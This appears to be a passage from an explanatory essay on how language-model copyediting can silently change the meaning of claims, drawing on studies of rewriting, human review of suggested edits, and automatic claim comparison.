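Some developers want to use models to verify scientific claims. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rewriting a claim can change the verdict. The claims came from scientific papers, each with a table or figure that either supports or refutes it. A model that was told to preserve the meaning rewrote the claims in several styles. Then 11 openly available models judged the original and rewritten versions against the same evidence.

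Accuracy mostly stayed the same, and simple grammar correction had little effect. Asking for a more cautious tone caused the clearest change. It raised the average probability that each of the 11 models assigned to "supported", by 0.018 to 0.062 for claims that the evidence supports and by 0.024 to 0.090 for claims that it refutes.

Making a claim more cautious is partly reasonable, but it changes the meaning. In one example, a model told to keep the meaning took the claim that 46.6% of participants were primary school graduates and added "approximately" before the number. If the table showed 47%, it would refute the original claim but support the revised one. Because the exact figure entails the approximate one, a filter that checks only whether the source entails the revision would let this edit through.

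Four researchers in language processing read 282 of the rewritten claims and judged 81.8% of them consistent with the original. The sample covered rewrites meant to impress reviewers or sound cautious, and claims where a model had inserted a single word. It included no plain grammar corrections, so the remaining 18.2% isn't an error rate for grammar checks.

The researchers agreed that most rewrites were consistent but often disagreed about which ones weren't. Their kappa was only 0.25, although another measure of agreement, less sensitive to one label being very common, was 0.71. If experts can't agree on whether "approximately" changes a claim, no automatic check can match everyone's judgment, so the writer has to decide.

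### What people accept when they review each edit

Software can leave that decision to the writer by presenting each edit as a suggestion. *Read, Revise, Repeat* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with IteraTeR, tested a system called R3 that works this way. R3 labels each suggested edit with a category such as "clarity", and the user accepts or rejects it. The system then revises the resulting text again, for up to three rounds.

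R3 uses a fine-tuned editing model, not a general-purpose one. Its four edit intentions exclude changes of meaning, so it combines a data filter like IteraTeR's with human review. Three linguists judged its suggestions for 30 documents alongside edits by the documents' human editors, without knowing which were which.

| Round | Human edits accepted | Model edits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7% | 49.2% |
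| 2 | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 56.7% |

In the first round, the linguists rejected about half of the edits from both sources, so many rejections were probably a matter of taste. The model fell behind in the third round. Du and colleagues suggest this is because it was then revising its own output, which differs from the human drafts it learned from. But the third round had only about 70 edits from each source, so the gap could be due to chance.

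They also let the system accept all of its own suggestions. Human review produced better documents than this unreviewed editing, with fewer rounds and fewer edits. This is good evidence that review improves the writing, but weaker evidence that it protects the meaning, because the linguists gave a single verdict on each edit and hadn't written the documents. Someone who doesn't know the research can't tell whether an edit that changes the accuracy in an abstract from 78% to 83% is wrong.

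English Wikipedia's 2026 rule on copyediting with language models warns that they can change the meaning of a text. This is a particular problem for an encyclopedia because its sentences usually cite a source. If a copyedit changes "the drug may help" to "the drug helps", the citation remains but may no longer support the sentence. To notice this, a reviewer has to compare the new sentence with both the old sentence and the cited source.

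### Why reviewers miss rare and fluent errors

Errors made by good models are hard to catch in review because they are rare and don't look wrong. In the DELEGATE-52 results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.4% of runs had no critical failure in the first ten edits. Someone who checked all ten edits in one of these runs would understandably start to trust the model, but about 16% of them had a critical failure in the next ten edits.

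Fluent writing makes changes in meaning harder to notice. A clumsy sentence makes a reader stop, but "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" looks fine to anyone who has forgotten the original. Reading only the revised text is therefore a poor way to check for these changes. Showing the changes side by side helps, but less so when the model has reworded everything, because a missing "not" is easy to overlook when half the words on the page are marked as changed.

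*Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) describes models that write out a list of explicit edits. This makes a revision easier to inspect, which is a practical reason to prefer small edits. The paper warns that even when the list is correctly formed and the model is confident, the edits can get the meaning wrong or introduce harmful changes into correct text. It recommends showing the proposed changes to a reviewer.

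### What automatic comparison can add

Software can catch the simplest changes in meaning. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes an editor for scientific manuscripts that limits each edit to a short span and locks numbers and citations. A lock on numbers would stop an accuracy of 78% from becoming 83%, but it would not stop the reversed comparison in the student's essay, which contains no numbers. When the model proposes an edit that is too long, PatchWrite rewrites the whole section instead, so the span limit offers no protection in those cases.

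Comparing claims could catch more. A program would list the claims in the source and in the revision, match them up, and show the writer any that are new, missing or different. For Claude Haiku's grammar edit, a good comparison would look like this:

| Student's draft | Edited version | What to show the writer |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits don't outweigh the drawbacks | The drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits | Reversed |
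| America is perhaps not ready | America is not ready | Stronger claim |
| The transition would cause lingering tension | The transition would cause tension | Lost detail |
| Nothing | The transition will last until production costs fall | New claim |

The writer can check a list of four short lines much more easily than two versions of an essay. The list is especially useful for deletions, because nothing in the revised text shows that a claim is missing. Laban and colleagues' program does something similar for recipes and ledgers, which have a predictable structure. Ordinary prose has no such structure, so a model would have to find and match the claims, and it would make mistakes.

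One overall similarity score from a model is a poor substitute for specialised programs, and it gives the writer nothing specific to check. Laban and colleagues compared general similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, with their own specialised programs. The general measures explained at most 25% of the variation in the programs' scores.

The WikiSTAR results give a rough estimate of how much work a claim-level check would save. GPT-5.4 found 74% of the new information in Wikipedia edits and wrongly flagged about 7% of the other edits. Suppose a model makes 1,000 edits to a long report and 10 of them add information. At those rates, the check would find about 7 of the 10 and also flag about 73 harmless edits. The writer would have 80 edits to read instead of 1,000, but the check would miss about 3 additions.

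That is probably acceptable for a newsletter. For the leaflet about kidney disease, someone should compare every edit with the original, and the automatic check is more useful alongside that review than in place of it.
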